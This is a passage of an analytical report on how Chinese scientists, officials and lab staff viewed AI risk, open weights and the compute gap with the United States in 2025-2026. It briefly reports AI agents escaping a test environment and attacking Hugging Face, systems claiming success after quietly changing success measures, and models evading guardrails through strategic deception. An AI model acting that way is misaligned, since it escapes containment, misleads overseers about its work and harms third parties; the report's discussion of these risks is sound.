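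*AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* (2026), an article in 经济参考报, a newspaper belonging to the state news agency Xinhua, describes how agents shifted concern at the forum from what a model outputs to what it does. Bengio told the forum that AI was improving fastest in areas such as reasoning, programming and autonomous action, and that safeguards might not keep up. Du Yuejin, a professor at Zhejiang University, told the newspaper that finding a flaw and patching it no longer works, because an agent combines a model with data, tools, permissions and a company's own procedures, and a failure in any one of them can set off failures in the rest.

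Some of the most specific remarks on open weights that week came from a science forum that the Shanghai AI Laboratory ran on 17 July. *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线* (龙 and 王, 2026) quotes two foreign speakers. Jeff Wu, an independent researcher, leaned strongly towards openness and found it hard to imagine a future in which a powerful AI was sealed off and nobody outside knew how it worked. But he accepted that some knowledge is dangerous to spread. Sören Mindermann of Cambridge University thought the question was how to open models, not whether to. He suggested removing the most dangerous knowledge about pandemics from the training data, because models rarely forget what they have learned, and having cloud companies check users' identities before giving them access to risky capabilities.

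Mindermann's first measure would work for a model that anyone can download, provided nobody trains the knowledge back in. The second would not stop someone with enough hardware to run the model at home. Open weights cause an even bigger problem for the 2023 statement, because a developer cannot instantly shut down copies on other people's machines. Yao and his fellow signatories would therefore need another safeguard for many of the best Chinese models.

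In late 2025, a group of Chinese legal scholars, joined by employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek, noted in the journal *Science* that China's rules exempt developers who release open models. They wrote that misuse of such models might create "extreme risks" and suggested more caution with the most advanced ones. Both companies publish their models' weights, so their employees' participation makes the warning more significant than one from scholars alone, although the article did not commit either company to withholding anything.

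Chinese scientists at the science forum also differed considerably over what AI can do. Zhou reported that over the past year AI's success rate on programming tasks had risen from about 5% to 88%, while the best models completed only 3% of scientific discovery tasks from start to finish, a figure that had barely moved in 18 months. He attributed the gap to the speed of feedback, because a programmer can check code in seconds and an experiment may take months. This suggests that AI will not soon run a biology laboratory, but it is less reassuring about recursive self-improvement, because much of AI research is writing and testing code.

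Several scientists from other fields were more doubtful about AI's abilities. Jin Qinxian of the Changping Laboratory said AI could not yet propose revolutionary hypotheses and humans would lead scientific discovery for a long time. Sun Baode, a materials scientist, said AI does not design experiments or gather data on its own initiative, though he also wanted safety to come first. Gao Xinbo, the president of Xidian University, was the most alarmed of the Chinese speakers 龙 and 王 quote. He thought guardrails added from outside had stopped working, because a system that can reason and plan can find their blind spots and deceive people strategically.

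### Reasons to rank the danger lower

The most developed case for prioritising other risks over loss of control came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry that helps to write AI standards and test models. In November 2025 it published a 58-page report on AI safety, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises. CAICT ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology behind them. Loss of control over AGI scores very high on severity but low on near-term likelihood and maturity, so CAICT rates it a "medium-low priority". Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries rank higher because they are likely and already possible, although they do much less harm.

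The authors knew about the foreign debate. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that they cite research from Germany and Stanford, and that their affiliations include the industry and public security ministries. A regulator with limited staff has good reason to deal first with harms people are already suffering.

The method's weakness is that near-term likelihood is a poor guide to when to start preparing. Suppose a disaster is very unlikely for ten years and then becomes likely, and the safeguard against it takes eight years to develop. A ranking by near-term likelihood would keep the disaster near the bottom until well after work on the safeguard should have begun. CAICT partly allows for this by recommending long-term monitoring and technical preparation. But ChinAI notes that CAICT's first safety benchmark, in April 2024, covered whether models sought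 power or were hostile to humanity, while the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up.

The ranking also predates July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Zaobao's *AI失控风险浮现 专家吁建立多层防线加强跨国合作* reported that Zhang Hongjiang, a visiting professor at Tsinghua, found this "quite shocking". He stressed that a model can do damage without malice, simply to complete its task. The incident fell far short of a permanent loss of human control, but CAICT could hardly call the underlying technology immature as confidently now.

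Ma Xingjun of Fudan University said in September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, that he still thinks AI is essentially a tool and that talk of an AI apocalypse is exaggerated. He was interviewed for 张 (2026), *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？*. Ma studies self-improving AI and has seen systems report success on a task after quietly changing how success was measured. He concludes that safety has to advance together with capability, which is close to Zhou's position.

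Other doubts are narrower. At a forum in the same month, Gao Yue of Shanghai Jiao Tong University said that robots cannot yet build other robots and are doing well if they can walk properly and keep a glass of water steady. Zhang Jie, a young researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argued that a model's danger should be judged with its defences in place, which leaves a fairly low risk. 吕 (2026) reported both remarks in *从"说错话"到"做错事"，AI安全焦点正在转移*. The complaint in the 2023 pause survey that large models were overrated is less plausible now than it was then.

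### Colleagues and officials

The same people appear repeatedly in these statements and forums. According to Concordia AI, Zhou and Bengio had already spoken at its safety forum in July 2024, along with Zeng Yi, the first author of the pause survey. Yao signed both the 2023 statement and the Shanghai Consensus. Among the Consensus signatories Concordia names, Zhu Yibo is the only founder of a Chinese model company. The views of a few dozen people cannot show what thousands of researchers think, and nobody has surveyed a representative sample of researchers in China on the text of either statement.

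The concern may extend beyond the usual signatories. At the September 2026 forum, Zhang Jie's colleague Shao Jing warned that a self-improving model can lose its original alignment after a few rounds. For example, a model that its makers had restricted to private storage might start posting files publicly. She also reported that agents operating a computer fell for risky links 50% to 80% of the time, and 20% to 50% of the time even with guardrails. Her worry is a more practical version of Zheng's, and she runs the experiments herself. But she works for Zhou, and people who speak at safety forums are more likely than their colleagues to care about safety.

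Other gatherings give a different impression. At a seminar on frontier AI risks in Beijing in July 2026, several scholars and industry participants raised misuse, cybersecurity, data leaks and disinformation, according to Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI global*. In 2025, 16 of WAIC's more than 100 smaller forums were on AI safety and governance, one more than the year before. Safety had reached the main stage but took up little more of the programme than before. Most plausibly, many Chinese researchers want AI to be safer, and a smaller group, of unknown size, fears human extinction.

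That smaller group has unusual access to power. Before WAIC in 2025, Yao and Hinton met Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo. In June 2026 Zhou argued in the Cyberspace Administration's official magazine that China must stop treating safety as an afterthought (Trivium China, *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices*, 2026). This access does not prove influence, because nobody outside the room knows whether Zheng mentioned loss of control to the Politburo, and officials may invite scientists who already agree with them. Three months before Zheng's briefing, one of China's seven most senior leaders had already warned in Davos against unrestrained AI competition.

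The scientists' influence is clearest in officials' language. At the 2025 plenary, Huo singled out the 45-degree law as a leading example of Chinese thinking on safety, a year after Zhou introduced it. Rules have been slower to change. President Xi called for emergency measures on AI in April 2025, the month of Zheng's briefing, and in September a standards body issued guidelines for responding to AI incidents. They cover harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, but not loss of control. In November an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the Cyberspace Administration organises, published a report on threats to human survival. Zeng Yi led the report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, but the official accounts of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI.

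By September 2026, Concordia was reporting that the regulator itself had flagged loss of control as a risk. The scientists may have contributed to this change, but the Hugging Face attack two months earlier probably did more to persuade officials than another joint statement could have.

In late 2025, Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, cited the warnings of leading AI scientists in proposing that the State Council have legal authority to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk systems, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. This would give the Chinese government a version of the shutdown power that Yao and his co-signatories wanted in 2023. The proposal would depend on a comprehensive AI law, and Zhou concedes that China's legal scholars disagree about whether the country needs one.

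## Lab leaders at the AGI-Next summit, January 2026

Few of the scientists who signed the warnings run a company that trains large models. On 10 January 2026, people who train them discussed China's prospects at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit that Tsinghua University and Zhipu co-hosted. Tang Jie, who convened it, is a Tsinghua professor and Zhipu's founder and chief scientist. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, and Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, also gave talks. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had recently become Tencent's chief AI scientist (not the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao), joined Tang and Lin on a panel by video. The fourth panellist was Yang Qiang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, who works on training models across organisations that cannot pool their data. Zhang Bo, the Tsinghua veteran who had warned of losing control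 of machines, gave the closing remarks.

DeepSeek did not attend because it was busy with a new model, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). ChinaTalk's translation cuts a 40-page Chinese transcript by half. Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) has a rougher but fuller English text of the talks and the panel, and Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) has another version of the panel. The longer texts matter here because ChinaTalk left out Lin's main remarks about danger.

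### The gap with the United States

Tang warned against reading too much into the success of Chinese open models. Nearly all the top five open models on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard were Chinese, he said, but the gap with the United States "might still be widening" because most American models are closed. The ranking leaves out the best American models, so it cannot show that China has overtaken the United States.

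This doesn't show that the gap is growing. Outsiders can pay to test most closed models, but Tang offered no scores over time. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) quotes him slightly differently, as saying that the United States has many models it has not released to the public. If he meant models that only the companies themselves can use, he could be right, but outsiders would have no way to check.

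Yang Zhilin was more upbeat. He said that Moonshot's Kimi K2 had beaten OpenAI by scoring 45% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test so hard that he could not answer 99% of its questions himself. But this was a single test that Yang chose, and Tang had just told the same audience that a model can do very well on individual benchmarks without being any better to use.

The moderator, Li Guangmi, asked the panel how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin called this a dangerous question, because speakers at such events are not supposed to dampen enthusiasm. When Li pressed him for a number, he said 20%, and added that even this was very optimistic.

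Most news reports changed Lin's figure. Business Today (2026), citing Bloomberg, and OODA Loop's *China AI has 'less than 20%' chance to exceed US* both put his estimate at less than 20%. Lin called 20% very optimistic, so he probably expects less, but he didn't say so. eWeek also attributed the estimate to researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and leading start-ups, but Lin was the only panellist to give a number. Yao Shunyu thought the probability was "quite high". Yang Qiang recalled that the internet began in the United States and that China soon produced world-leading applications such as WeChat. Tang acknowledged a gap in research but gave no odds.

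Yao Shunyu was optimistic because, he argued, once somebody has shown that a method works, Chinese teams can reproduce it within months and often do it better, as happened in manufacturing and electric vehicles. He saw three obstacles to leading. The first is that China lacks advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, and the software that goes with the chips. The second is that its business customers are less willing to pay for AI than American ones. The third, which he considered more important, is that China may not have enough people willing to take very risky bets. Many Chinese researchers will work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, because they know it can be done, but far fewer will try to give a model long-term memory, because nobody knows how to do it or whether it is possible.

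He put much of the difference down to time rather than a fixed national trait, since OpenAI started on this work in 2022 and Chinese companies in 2023. He also thought American laboratories might differ more from one another than from Chinese ones. Tang replied that China now has young researchers who take real risks, including Lin and Yao Shunyu.

Lin and Yao Shunyu may have disagreed less about China's abilities than about what it means to lead. Asked who would introduce the next major paradigm if one emerged in 2027, Yao Shunyu picked OpenAI. He could still rate a Chinese company's chances of leading highly if he thought it could win without inventing the method, as Chinese carmakers did with electric vehicles. Lin was thinking about the research that produces new methods, and his answer was mostly about computing power.

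### The compute gap in numbers

Lin estimated that the US has 10 to 100 times as much computing power as China. He also said that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of theirs into next-generation research, while his side uses the vast majority of its computing power for "delivery", meaning serving customers. The gap in computing power for research would therefore be much larger than the overall gap.

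Lin did not say what share of computing power goes to research, so the shares here are invented. Suppose a Chinese laboratory has 100 units of computing power and uses 80 to serve customers, which leaves 20 for research. An American laboratory has 1,000 units and uses half of them, or 500, for research. It has 10 times as much computing power in total but 25 times as much for research. If it had 10,000 units, the top of Lin's range, it would have 250 times as much for research.

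| Chinese laboratory's share spent on customers | Units left for research | American research advantage at 10 times the total | At 100 times the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 80% | 20 | 25 times | 250 times |
| 90% | 10 | 50 times | 500 times |

Research gets the computing power that customers don't use, so small changes in demand can affect it greatly. Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing power and uses 80 to serve customers. If customers want 10% more, serving them takes 88 units and research falls from 20 units to 12, a cut of 40%. Another 20 units would double the lab's research if none of them went to customers. A few extra chips could therefore matter a great deal to someone in Lin's position, even though they would barely change the ratio of computing power between the two countries.

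Lin's estimate is rough. It is unclear whether "ours" meant Alibaba's computing power or China's. Alibaba also runs a large cloud business, so his team may have had more customer demand to meet than researchers at a smaller company.

Li said that computing power at every leading model company grows about tenfold a year. If so, a lab with a tenth of its rival's computing power is one year behind, and a lab with a hundredth is two years behind, and neither will catch up if all of them keep growing at that rate.

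The speakers thought efficiency could make up some of the difference in computing power. Yang Zhilin said Moonshot gets the same result from half as much data by training its models with Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters. For a model of a given size, half the data means roughly half the computation. That would cut a 25-fold computing disadvantage to about 12-fold, unless the American laboratory adopted the same method.

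Tang expected diminishing returns from making models larger. He said a company might spend one or two billion on a much larger training run and get very little for it. He proposed judging laboratories by "intelligence efficiency", or how much a model improves for a given investment. Lin suspected that rich laboratories waste many of their chips, while poor ones have to make their algorithms and hardware work well together. He had missed a chance to do this himself in 2021, when Alibaba's chip team asked him whether models would still use the Transformer design in three years, the time it needed to produce a chip. He replied that he didn't even know whether he would still be at Alibaba. Models did still use it, and he regretted not having pushed the team to go ahead.

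### What the speakers said about danger

Yang Zhilin addressed the possibility of catastrophe most directly, at the end of a talk mostly about training methods. He described a conversation with Kimi, his company's model, about whether AGI would help people explore the universe or threaten humanity. The answer he recounted was that AI could raise the limits of human civilisation and help with problems such as cancer and energy. According to that answer, development should continue despite the risks, because stopping would mean giving up "the upper bound of human civilization". People might manage the risks well, since every technological breakthrough has had some, and they should not let fear stop progress. It is unclear from the translations where Kimi's answer ends and Yang's begins, but he plainly agreed with the conclusion.

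Yang compares only continuing with giving up, but a company could also wait a year for better safety tests. Any cure for cancer that depended on its next model would arrive up to a year late, and many people could die as a result, but civilisation would lose none of its long-term potential. A permanent loss of control could destroy that potential. Yang's argument is therefore strong against abandoning AI but much weaker against a pause or slowdown. Earlier breakthroughs also offer little reassurance, because people could still change course after them, an ability they would lose in a permanent loss of control.

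Kimi's agreement doesn't strengthen the case, because Moonshot trained the model and Yang had said a few minutes earlier that creating a model means deciding what values it should pursue.

Yang accepted that AI might threaten humanity but argued for continuing to develop it because of what everyone stands to gain. Unlike Marc Andreessen, he did not appeal to national rivalry.

Lin was more specific about what could go wrong. He wanted future models to act on signals from their surroundings without waiting to be told, and he recognised that this would create a new safety problem. In Geopolitechs's version, he worries less about a model saying the wrong thing than doing it, such as throwing a bomb into a conference hall. He compared the solution to raising a child, who needs the right values as well as abilities. He proposed no test or limit, and he still called this kind of learning very important.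 Six months later, the same shift from words to actions dominated the safety forum at WAIC.

Tang treated machine self-awareness as a research goal that was possible and worth exploring, and said that AI might one day be conscious. Zhang Bo might have been expected to object, because he had previously warned of catastrophe if machines developed "subjective consciousness".

In milder closing remarks, Zhang Bo described three stages in which a machine becomes a "subject". In the first, it can carry out tasks, which AI already does. In the second, it can bear responsibility, which he considered desirable but technically very hard. In the third, it has experience and consciousness, which he said people fear most. He told the company leaders that they might not need to think that far ahead and could concentrate on the first two stages, as long as they dealt with alignment and governance.

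He questioned whether machines should be aligned with people at all, since people can be greedy and deceitful and machines originally were not. He used "governance" mainly to mean governing the people who build and use AI. He said entrepreneurs should take responsibility for this and urged the best students to start companies, which he had strongly opposed before large language models appeared. He did not explain who would restrain a company that neglected its duties.

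Zhang Bo also said that developers who use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success, can set a goal but cannot be sure that training will settle on it. He called this lack of control the method's biggest problem, and included "controllable" learning in his definition of AGI. Tang had described reinforcement learning as central to Zhipu's recent progress in coding.

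Nobody on the panel proposed a regulator, red lines, a pause or an agreement with the United States. Li had asked about business strategy, the next paradigm, agents and China's chances, so this is weak evidence of the panellists' views. Yang Zhilin and Lin each brought up danger without being asked.

### Which race they were in

The speakers described commercial competition in the most detail. Tang said that Zhipu, Qwen and Kimi keep overtaking one another, and that Zhipu led on the day it released GLM-4.5. He said a company might have six months to meet a need before others catch up, and that a wrong choice could waste half a year. Lin boasted a little that Qwen's coding model had once been the second most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Yang Qiang recommended learning from how Palantir, the American defence contractor, adapts AI to the needs of business customers.

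Li asked about moving "from followers today to leaders in the future", and the panellists answered by discussing a gap, its causes and the chances of closing it. None of them said what would happen to China if it failed to catch up.

Lin came closest when Li asked whether he was afraid. He said that people in the industry cannot let themselves be fearful and are lucky to work on large models at all. He said he would accept not having the strongest model if his brought enough value to human society. Someone who believed that second place meant permanent subordination could hardly say that sincerely. Lin may just have been being modest in public, but he could have talked about working harder instead.

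Their views on self-improvement also fit poorly with the idea of an existential race. Yao Shunyu said that Anthropic's Claude had written 95% of the code for the Claude project and was helping to improve itself. This is an early form of recursive self-improvement, but he expected gradual change rather than a sudden leap. Lin also thought the technology was advancing steadily and only felt exponential to people watching it. Yang Zhilin hoped to keep improving Kimi for another ten to twenty years, up to a version he called K100.

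Speakers at the summit often used "AGI" to mean something modest. Lin described it as solving unusual problems for users who have searched everywhere and found no help. Zhang Bo complained that people use the term because it is attractive, when they are really building language models that can carry out complex tasks. Tang had a larger ambition, which included machines that ask what "I" means, but he had set it out in 2019 as a plan for the next thirty years.

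The panel showed evidence of commercial rivalry and a wish to catch up, but none of an existential race. This evidence is limited because only five or six people spoke, they spoke in public, and none were from DeepSeek. Someone who secretly believed in an existential race could also have given Yao Shunyu's answer about chips, since chips would help in any kind of race.

### Candour or an appeal for chips and money

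The modest forecasts were partly requests for support. Tang suggested that the government could improve conditions so that people like Lin spent less time on delivery and more on innovation. Li ended the panel by calling for more capital and computing power for young researchers, so that in three to five years China might have equivalents of Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder. Tang had a direct interest in such help because Zhipu, according to ChinaTalk, concentrates on state customers.

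Lin may have been complaining about his own employer as much as about any government. American export controls limited the supply of chips, but Alibaba decided how much of its computing power went to customers. The Chinese government also influenced the supply. eWeek notes that Washington had recently approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, but that Beijing had reportedly urged some companies to pause purchases and use domestic chips.

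There are also good reasons to think the speakers meant what they said. They were talking to a Chinese audience, and Lin felt pressure to be positive. Zhipu had just gone public in Hong Kong, and telling new shareholders that American rivals may be pulling away was unlikely to help its share price. Yao Shunyu also wanted better access to chips but was optimistic, so speakers didn't have to be pessimistic to ask for chips. If customers really were using up most of Lin's computing power, he had good reason both to doubt China's chances and to ask for more computing power, and he was most likely doing both.

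Lin left Alibaba within two months. Semafor's *Chinese tech firms struggle to keep pace in AI race* (2026) reported on 6 March that he was the third top executive to leave, and that the company had responded by pledging more resources for its foundational models. The report also mentioned his January remarks, but their timing doesn't show that they caused his departure. The pledge suggests that the shortage he described was real, or at least that Alibaba wanted to reassure its remaining staff.

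It is unclear whether Lin would still say 20%. In August, Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) described a Bloomberg analysis that found the American lead had narrowed, although the best American systems remained ahead on benchmarks. Chinese laboratories were winning customers worldwide with lower prices. For models that outsiders can test, this counts against Tang's suspicion that the gap was widening. It also fits Yao Shunyu's idea of leading by doing a proven thing better or more cheaply. Lin's forecast was for 2029 to 2031, and a narrower gap in 2026 does not show that a Chinese company will lead by then.

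## What visitors heard inside Chinese AI labs in spring 2026

Most speakers at AGI-Next were senior people talking in public. In late April and early May 2026, a group of writers and researchers, mainly from the United States and Britain, spent about nine days visiting Chinese laboratories and met the younger staff who train the models. One visitor was Nathan Lambert, who works on language models at the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. He published his impressions on 7 May in *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, on Interconnects.

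Few of the researchers he met had developed views on AI's long-term social risks, and many saw their job as building the best model. They spoke respectfully of other labs. He wrote that America's "cut-throat geopolitical conversation" had not reached them at all.

### How the conversations took place

Lambert stopped at Alibaba's Beijing campus on his way from the airport to his hotel. In the next 36 hours he visited Z.ai, Moonshot, Tsinghua University, the delivery company Meituan, the phone and electric car maker Xiaomi, and investor Kai-Fu Lee's company 01.ai. He later saw other companies, including Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay.

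Many of the conversations were off the record, so readers usually cannot tell how many people held a view or which company they worked for. Kevin Xu, another member of the group, also wrote composite accounts of what he heard on his blog, Interconnected (separate from Lambert's Interconnects). He writes that some meetings were formal and took place in large conference rooms, while others happened over Domino's pizza or in hotel lobbies.

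The podcaster Grace Shao, in *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, later asked Lambert how the group got in. He said the companies were courting Western audiences. Two to four communications or operations staff usually sat in, with up to five at Alibaba, and some researchers had their managers in the room. Researchers in that position have little reason to admit that they fear their own product or despise a competitor. Lambert pointed out that American companies supervise such meetings too. He told critics who thought he had been too polite that visitors have to start somewhere, and that good relations might let him raise more sensitive subjects later.

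The hosts' motives were no secret in China. China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, an account by a traveller from the China Media Project, reports that the *Beijing News* quoted an anonymous source about the visit. The source said that Chinese developers had more practical experience than these visitors, and that the exchange was a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas.

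### Five accounts of one trip

Lambert, Xu, the China Chatbot writer and Afra Wang were on the same trip, which SAIL Media organised. Wang (2026) says in *Mandate of AI* that she was the only one in the group who grew up in China. Matt White (2026) names Lambert and SAIL among his companions in *Eight Days in China*. White runs AI technology at the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, and he already had friends at several of the laboratories.

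If all five report the same remark, that is good evidence that somebody said it, but not that it is five times as common as a remark only one of them reports. Their interpretations are not independent either. Wang thanks "Nathan" for reading her draft, the China Chatbot writer thanks Wang for commenting on their draft, and Xu borrows Wang's phrase "monastic intensity" to describe the researchers.

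The travellers did not all attend the same meetings. White and Xu spent time with DeepSeek, which Lambert said was the only lab the group could not visit on the days it wanted. Lambert left before the visit to MiniMax, a Shanghai company that makes language and video models.

### Students in the core teams

Lambert found that students made up a large share of the core contributors at every laboratory. According to Xu, most of the "interns" he met were doctoral students on one- or two-year placements who had the same access to data and computing power as full-time employees. White puts their average age at around 25, and one laboratory told him it had high school students on its team.

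When the visitors asked why, the laboratories said that experience in other kinds of AI counted for little because the field was so new. More than one told Xu that looking for ideas at academic conferences had become a waste of time, because papers take so long to appear. Professors also benefit from lending their students to companies, because universities lack the computing power to test the students' ideas. The companies have that power and let them publish together.

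According to Lambert, OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer internships, and people at Google worry that interns working on Gemini will be kept away from anything important. The visitors were therefore partly comparing Chinese doctoral students with older and more prominent Americans. Lambert told Shao that students at his American institute also see their job as making the model excellent, and that mentors in the United States describe such a position as free of bureaucracy and politics. As with the surveys of elite students, some of the apparent national difference may come from age and rank.

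Students also don't decide what a company releases or how much it spends on safety. When Shao asked about releasing models, Lambert guessed that one senior person decided at most laboratories. He said the group had not talked to those people, so it was hard to know what they really thought.

### What the researchers said about risk

Lambert asked about the economic upheaval AI might cause, what might come after AGI and how models ought to behave. The more philosophical questions seemed to confuse even researchers who spoke good English, and he describes such questions as "a category error to them". One researcher answered with the writer Dan Wang's idea that engineers run China and lawyers run the United States.

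Researchers at several laboratories defined AGI for Xu as the point when AI can replace them. They said this cheerfully and expected to move on to something else. White, who was on the same trip, reports that in eight days nobody described their work on AI agents as building tools to replace their colleagues. The two accounts give very different impressions of how these laboratories think about work, but they can both be true, since someone may want to automate his own job without selling the product as a way to lay off other people.

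The researchers had more to say about making current systems safe. One developer who trained a company's agents told China Chatbot that the main challenge was stopping them from hacking websites. The developer's team had written its own safety framework and also drawn on work by METR, an American organisation that evaluates what advanced AI systems can do. Technicians had been working on such problems for months before the Cyberspace Administration published its opinions on agents. The Hugging Face attack in July showed that the developer had good reason to worry.

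White summarises the position as "Safety is present, not dominant." Most of the major laboratories had safety researchers, and he considered their work genuine, but they concentrated on content moderation, regulatory compliance and preventing misuse. Lambert's first finding was that the people he met had few developed views about AI's effects on society. That is a different subject from whether an agent obeys instructions, so the finding does not show that Chinese laboratories ignore safety.

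Some technicians at Moonshot told China Chatbot that safety research was "overrated" and that their company had too little computing power to need to study the dangers of superintelligence. One was more worried about jobs than about existential risk.

Their argument is not convincing, because a shortage of chips may only delay Moonshot in building a dangerous system. Lambert places Chinese models three to nine months behind the best American ones. If the gap stayed at nine months, Moonshot would reach any dangerous level of capability nine months after the leader. It could use that time to learn from the leader's mistakes, provided that the leader published them and none was catastrophic. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, had accepted in January that AI might threaten humanity. His staff may disagree with him, or they may think the danger is real and that richer companies should study it.

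Nathan Labenz, an American podcaster, reported more activity after spending two weeks in Beijing and Shanghai in July, around the WAIC conference. In Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, he says he found considerably more work on AI safety and governance than Western observers typically assume. He devotes the second episode to rebutting the claim that China does not care about AI safety. His trip was independent of Lambert's, but he attributes nothing to named people and admits that he met mostly English speakers. He was also looking at regulation and research institutions, where people are more likely to have thought about safety and governance than doctoral students working to make models run faster.

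### Humility or the system

In the first version of his article, Lambert attributed the researchers' reticence to their "extreme humility" and wrote that they did not want to comment on issues they were not informed about. He changed the passage the same day to say that the researchers grew up in a system that does not encourage debate or opinions about how society should be structured and changed. In a dated note, he quotes the words he removed and adds that humility may still play a part.

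Lambert mentions no further interviews between the two versions. He reconsidered why people had given the same answers, and their reasons matter much for what one can infer about their beliefs. A researcher who is asked whether AI will put millions of people out of work might reply that his job is to build the model. If he is being humble, he thinks he doesn't know enough to have a firm opinion. He isn't hiding one, so he would also answer "don't know" on an anonymous questionnaire.

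If the system explains his reply, he may never have formed an opinion, because nobody at school or work ever wanted one, and he would answer the questionnaire the same way. But he may also have a strong opinion and have learned not to share it with strangers, in which case he would answer the questionnaire differently from how he answered Lambert. The humility explanation supports the conclusion that few of these researchers have settled beliefs about social risk, while the corrected explanation leaves open whether they lack such beliefs or keep them private.

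Wang accepts Lambert's observation but rejects explanations based on a Chinese engineering temperament. She thinks an unstated social contract leaves questions about jobs, inequality and human meaning to the state and the academic institutions it supports. Like Xu, she heard researchers predict their own replacement by AI, and she calls this answer "the wisdom of what not to say". It is the safest answer to give Westerners who may write everything down.

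Xu's explanation is more about incentives. An American researcher who worries about AI can lobby politicians or argue in public, while an ordinary Chinese researcher has no comparable way to influence policy and so has little reason to spend time on the subject. The researchers he met agreed that AI should be safe and thought their government could and should work out how to ensure it. In Xu's account they mostly lack developed opinions, whereas in Wang's they may have opinions that they don't express.

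A reader commenting on Interconnects blamed education instead. The reader wrote that most people in the field studied science or engineering at universities that offer far less general education than American ones, and that they leave ethical questions to specialists. Many Chinese scholars write about AI's social effects, but they and the people in the field seldom talk to each other.

Lambert also noticed that researchers often shrugged off questions about business as not their problem. Fear of the authorities is unlikely to explain this, because corporate strategy is a much safer topic politically than the future of society. Humility or a narrow view of their job fits better, although researchers might also avoid discussing money in front of a press officer.

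Many of the researchers most likely really had not thought much about the long term, and the Moonshot conversations also support this reading. China Chatbot describes the meeting there as strikingly informal, a setting in which people hiding serious fears might have hinted at them. Instead, Moonshot's technicians called safety research overrated, which no press officer would have told them to say.

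People with strong views still had good reasons to be careful that week. On 27 April, during the trip, the Chinese government ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI company founded by Chinese engineers. White reports that the government also banned some Manus executives from leaving the country.

Language may also have contributed. According to Xu, the young researchers could discuss technical topics in English without much difficulty, but they may not have been able to discuss moral philosophy as easily. Lambert told a reader that about 30% of the visitors spoke Mandarin.

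### Respect and rivalry

Lambert found the Chinese labs more like an ecosystem than "battling tribes". Researchers there admired DeepSeek for its research and feared ByteDance, whose Doubao is China's most popular chatbot. He writes that in the United States, lab staff quickly become heated when they talk off the record about other labs.

A reader who claimed to work at one of the laboratories he had mentioned disagreed, replying on Interconnects that tribalism between Chinese laboratories is real, though probably less dramatic than at some American ones, and that people may not have wanted to show it to a visitor. Nobody can check who wrote this, but it is plausible that employees would avoid showing such rivalry to guests.

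Other members of the group also noticed the competition. Wang saw real rivalry and some drama, though nothing like the feud between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. White calls the competition fierce and says it sometimes occurs between teams at the same company. He heard about two teams that worked on the same problem, refused to share intermediate results and raced to show better numbers at the next internal demo.

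Another Interconnects reader, who visited Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen in late 2025, found that most entrepreneurs named other Chinese start-ups rather than American companies as their main competitors.

The self-described employee also objected to Lambert's praise for Chinese engineering culture. The reader wrote that this culture helps a laboratory work quickly, but that building superintelligence also requires people "mature enough to take responsibility for intelligence", who can think about society, politics and morality. The reader added that a pure engineering mindset often overwhelms these perspectives, as does power. If the reader does work at one of these laboratories, at least one employee holds the kind of views Lambert rarely heard and has expressed them in an online comment. That fits Wang's idea that people keep such views to themselves in meetings. But the reader's complaint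 that the engineering mindset often prevails also supports Lambert's description of the usual attitude.

### Whether geopolitics had reached the researchers

Wang goes further than Lambert: "In China, the AI people simply don't think about the race at all." She makes an exception for some scholars of international relations, who like to call China America's "near-peer". Almost nobody in the laboratories thought they were that close. One founder told her the best talent was still leaving China, although White came away believing more of it was staying or returning.

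Geopolitics still affected these researchers' work. Lambert found every laboratory desperate for more Nvidia chips. A founder told Wang that his company had to buy chips from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei but didn't use them. White reports that on 24 April the Chinese government privately told several AI companies, including Moonshot and ByteDance, to refuse American investment unless they had official approval.

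The researchers almost certainly knew about all this. White's observation is narrower than Wang's and easier to believe. He found that these events did not change his conversations with engineers, who wanted to do good research and compete on benchmarks. But hosts hoping to impress mostly American guests were unlikely to tell them that China had to beat the United States, so the fact that they didn't is weaker evidence than Wang suggests.

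Visitors in July heard more about politics. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) says that its contacts' main grievances were export controls and the American entity list, a trade blacklist. The goodwill gesture they asked for most was removal from the list. In spring, Lambert had found people at Z.ai cautiously excited that their company was on the list, because it marked the company as important. Asia Society's contacts may have included more executives and policy specialists, who have more reason than researchers to care about trade rules.

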